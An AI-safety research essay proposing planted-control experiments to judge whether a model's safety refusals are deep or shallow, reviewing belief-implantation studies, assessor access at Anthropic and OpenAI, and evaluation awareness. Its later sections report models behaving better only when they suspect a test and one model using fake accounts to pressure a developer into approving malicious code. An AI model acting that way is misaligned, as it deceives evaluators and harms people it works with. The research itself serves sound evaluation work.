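An evaluator who doesn't know how a commercial model acquired a behavior can compare it with a similar behavior that they plant themselves. The evaluator trains some copies of the model to have a narrow version of the planted behavior and others to have a broad version, then perturbs all of them in the same way. If the broad versions reliably last longer, how long the original behavior lasts under that perturbation is evidence of how broad it is. Earlier experiments have used each part of this approach, but no one has tested the whole procedure.

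### Choosing the behavior and planting controls

"The model is safe" is too vague to test. "The model declines to help people make dangerous chemicals" is specific enough, and it has several possible explanations:

- The model has stored a stock refusal and repeats it.
- It reacts to surface features, such as the name of a chemical.
- It has a general disposition against helping people hurt others.
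- It suspects a test, and would help if it didn't.

The planted behavior should be of the same kind but new to the model, so that earlier training doesn't already support it. Suppose the model readily imitates living writers. The evaluator could train some copies to decline to imitate living novelists, and others to decline to imitate any living person, including songwriters, politicians and the user's colleagues. All the copies should still agree to imitate Shakespeare. A copy that won't imitate him has probably just learned to refuse more often.

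Training the two versions on different refusals would make the comparison unfair, because the broad set would also be more varied. In the experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues, models generalized differently from the same fine-tuning after training on different documents about the intended behavior. An evaluator could therefore train some copies on documents that state the narrow rule and others on documents that state the broad one, then train all of them on the same refusals to imitate novelists.

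The evaluator should also vary repetition deliberately, because duplicates can make recited text look stable. That gives four kinds of copy, each trained on 1,000 refusals:

| | 20 refusals, 50 times each | 1,000 different refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents state the narrow rule** | Narrow, repetitive | Narrow, varied |
| **Documents state the broad rule** | Broad, repetitive | Broad, varied |

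Comparing rows shows the effect of breadth, and comparing columns shows the effect of repetition. A fifth kind of copy, trained on the same amount of unrelated text, provides a baseline.

Before perturbing the copies, the evaluator has to check that they turned out as planned. Emergent misalignment suggests that models can learn a general solution even when a narrow one would fit, so some "narrow" copies may also decline to imitate songwriters.

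The copies should also start out equally strong, and refusal rates alone can't establish this. Suppose one copy gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.70. If both always choose the most probable opening, both refuse every time. Now suppose a disturbance lowers the log-odds of refusing by 2 in each. The first copy's probability falls only to 0.993, but the second's falls to 0.24. The second copy stops refusing because it was weaker from the start, regardless of its breadth.

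### Applying the disturbances

Each copy also has the original refusal about dangerous chemicals, so one disturbance tests both behaviors under the same conditions. The evaluator would then:

1. Apply the disturbance at several sizes, such as 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps of further training.
2. At each size, measure the behavior on trained cases and on unfamiliar ones, along with some unrelated abilities to detect general damage.
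3. Retrain each copy on the planted behavior and count the examples it needs, using the baseline copies for comparison.
4. Repeat the whole process, including the planting, with different random seeds.

A single measurement can misrank the stability of two behaviors. One might keep 80% of its strength after 100 steps but 10% after 1,000, while another keeps 60% and then 50%. Results on unfamiliar cases also matter because a behavior can weaken on them while staying strong on the cases it was trained on, as in ungrokking.

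The choice of disturbance depends on what the evaluator wants to know and has access to:

| Disturbance | What it can show | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting examples and retraining | Whether the behavior depended on those examples | Training data and the ability to retrain | Moderate for fine-tuning, usually prohibitive for pretraining |
| Estimating deletion with influence functions | Which examples probably supported it | Training data and weights | A gradient for every candidate text |
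| Random noise in the weights | Whether it survives undirected damage | Weights | Testing many noisy copies |
| Deleting low-curvature directions | Whether it depends on parts of the weights that few texts use | Weights and representative text | Estimating curvature and choosing layers |
| Further training on unrelated material | Whether it survives ordinary later training | A fine-tuning interface | One training run per seed |
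| Further training on the opposite behavior | How easily someone could undo it | A fine-tuning interface that accepts such data | Often very low, since ten examples can be enough |
| Retraining on the behavior | Whether a trace remains after it disappears | A fine-tuning interface and a comparable untrained model | Several short training runs |

Planting the controls also requires fine-tuning. Ideally, the evaluator would start from a version of the model saved before safety training, so that the planted behavior enters at the same stage as the original one. An evaluator who can fine-tune only through an interface that hides the weights can't measure how far the weights moved, which makes the results harder to compare with those from other models.

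### Tests of how deeply a model holds a belief

A similar set of tests already exists for facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave language models false beliefs and measured how deeply the models held them. One false belief was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tried three ways of implanting each belief in a model with 70 billion weights: stating it persuasively in the prompt, editing selected weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 varied documents that treated it as true.

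Their tests covered three properties:

- **Generality.** The model had to use the fact in tasks that only indirectly involved it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticize a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
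- **Internal representation.** Probes checked whether the model's internal activity treated the fact like other true statements.

Generality did not always come with robustness. Models that got the fact from a prompt used it widely but often gave it up in the debate. Models trained on documents also used it widely, and they usually defended it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. Results could also conflict within a single model. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text.

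The study also shows why implanted controls matter. Slocum and colleagues used artificial documents to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, then trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Because both sets of facts came from artificial documents, the probes couldn't succeed just by recognizing that kind of training. They still detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. Without the true facts as controls, the probes detected more of the false facts, perhaps because they could use traces of the artificial documents. An evaluator without such controls could have mistaken those traces for evidence that the model disbelieved the false facts.

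These tests would need changes before an evaluator could use them for alignment. Slocum and colleagues' robustness tests change only the prompt, so they don't measure whether a belief survives changes to the weights. The team also studied isolated facts and named values as a subject for further work. The generality tests would be the easiest to adapt. For example, the evaluator could ask a copy to plan a web service that imitates a songwriter, instead of asking the copy to imitate the songwriter itself.

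Stability can be hard to compare fairly across training methods. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to believe whatever facts their prompts listed. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs held up less well under repeated challenges than beliefs from standard document training. The new method used about 200 to 500 documents per fact, while the standard one used 10,000, so some of the difference in robustness could come from the amount of training.

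### What survival would add

The planted copies' survival rates indicate how much weight the evaluator should give to a result. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the evaluator thinks the original refusal is equally likely to reflect deep or shallow alignment. After some disturbance, 80% of the broad copies and 40% of the narrow ones still have the planted refusal. If the original refusal also survives, and the same rates apply to it, the probability that it is deep becomes

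$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.40} = 0.67.$$

If it doesn't survive, the probability falls to 25%.

Suppose the evaluator learns that the safety data contained many near-identical refusals. The right comparison is then the repetitive narrow copies, 70% of which survived. If the evaluator uses 70% instead of 40%, survival raises the probability only to 53%, and failure lowers it only to 40%.

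An evaluator may need many copies to measure such rates. With ten of each kind, the gap between 80% and 40% is about twice its standard error, the amount it would typically vary by chance. For the gap between 80% and 70% to be about twice its standard error, the evaluator would need about 150 of each kind.

Running more tests helps only if they can fail for different reasons. Suppose the refusal survives three disturbances, each with the same survival rates as before. The probability that it is deep depends on how closely the three results are linked:

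| Survival rate of shallow refusals | After one test | After three independent tests | After three tests that always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| 70% | 53% | 60% | 53% |

If repetition makes a narrow refusal persist after one example is deleted, it may also help the refusal persist after the curvature edit and further training. An evaluator who treated the three results as independent would then be too confident. In the first row, the second and third tests would add no information if they always agreed with the first.

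A test on unfamiliar cases adds more, because repeating a narrow refusal doesn't make it apply to new kinds of request. Suppose 90% of deep refusals and 20% of shallow ones would pass. Passing this test as well would raise the probability that a refusal is deep from 67% to 90%, or from 53% to 84%. The test also requires no disturbance, so an evaluator interested in breadth should usually start there. Stability tests are more useful for checking whether that breadth will last, or when it's hard to think of cases unfamiliar to the model.

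The rates measured on planted behavior may not apply to the original refusal. A developer's safety training may use far more data than the evaluator can, and the amount of data can affect durability. The evaluator could plant the behavior with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples and check whether the gap between broad and narrow copies persists. If the gap shrinks as the data grow, the rates from small experiments would make survival look like stronger evidence about a commercial model than it is.

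### What outside assessors can see

An evaluator can test unfamiliar cases with prompts alone, but needs more access to apply the disturbances. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made its prerelease observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 by sending requests to the model through an API and using some information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside assessors work inside the companies.

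Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories.

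METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Similar redactions could prevent readers from checking a stability test, since its result depends on the amount of training data, how much it repeats and the learning rate. Anthropic gives training information as an example of what can be too commercially sensitive to publish.

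OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access depends on the assessment. The terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the assessors' own announcements describe the following arrangements:

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Selected models and saved versions, relevant training data, records of training changes, tools and compute |
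| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Responses from saved versions, records of training and evaluation, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture problems such as deception | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning text, selected evaluations and transcripts |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals |

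Apollo Research has the access that comes closest to what the full procedure needs. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, which might be enough time for a small set of planted controls. It isn't clear whether the promised tools would let the team fine-tune the models.

Transluce has a narrower arrangement with OpenAI. Its announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describes a six-week project and doesn't mention fine-tuning or changing weights. Transluce's staff can use some of their own tests and request more access, and they will publish what they requested and whether OpenAI agreed. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

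Other researchers have made similar criticisms of the whole program. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Talking to employees could matter for a stability test, because those who built a safety dataset may know that most of its refusals came from one template. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

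Evaluators who can't train a model can still learn something from its saved checkpoints. If a refusal appears early in training, they can test it in each later checkpoint and plot how much it declines as the developer trains the model on other things. But they can't choose the perturbation or add planted controls, and the developer may have continued to train the refusal between checkpoints.

### Models that suspect a test

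A model could pass all of these checks even if it behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. Recent models do sometimes act on such a suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even whether it made it better or worse.

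In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Adding the line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed especially revealing in earlier tests.

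Those figures show how a model's awareness of being tested could distort a stability test. Suppose an evaluator always includes the line, and a disturbance stops Fable 5.2 from responding to it but changes nothing else. Cheating would rise from 7% to 34%, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model's honesty was fragile. The evaluator might also miss a real change if a disturbance made the model less honest in ordinary use but didn't change how it behaves when it suspects a test.

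Assessors already disagree about such cases. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its safety case.

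An evaluator can partly control for test awareness by testing each model with and without a statement that it is being tested, both before and after the disturbance. If the behavior declines equally in both conditions, the decline is less likely to come from a change in how the model responds to the statement. This doesn't rule out test awareness, because a model can respond to other signs that it is being tested. Measurements of internal activity could help, but the evaluator would have to check that they still work after the weights change.

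Planted controls don't automatically solve the problem either. Suppose the evaluator tests the original refusal with requests for a dangerous chemical and the planted refusal with requests to imitate a living novelist. The model might be much more likely to identify the chemical requests as a test, because they look like a safety test and the novelist requests look ordinary. To compare the two refusals fairly, the evaluator would have to measure how likely the model is to identify each kind of request as a test, and make the dangerous requests resemble real use as closely as possible.
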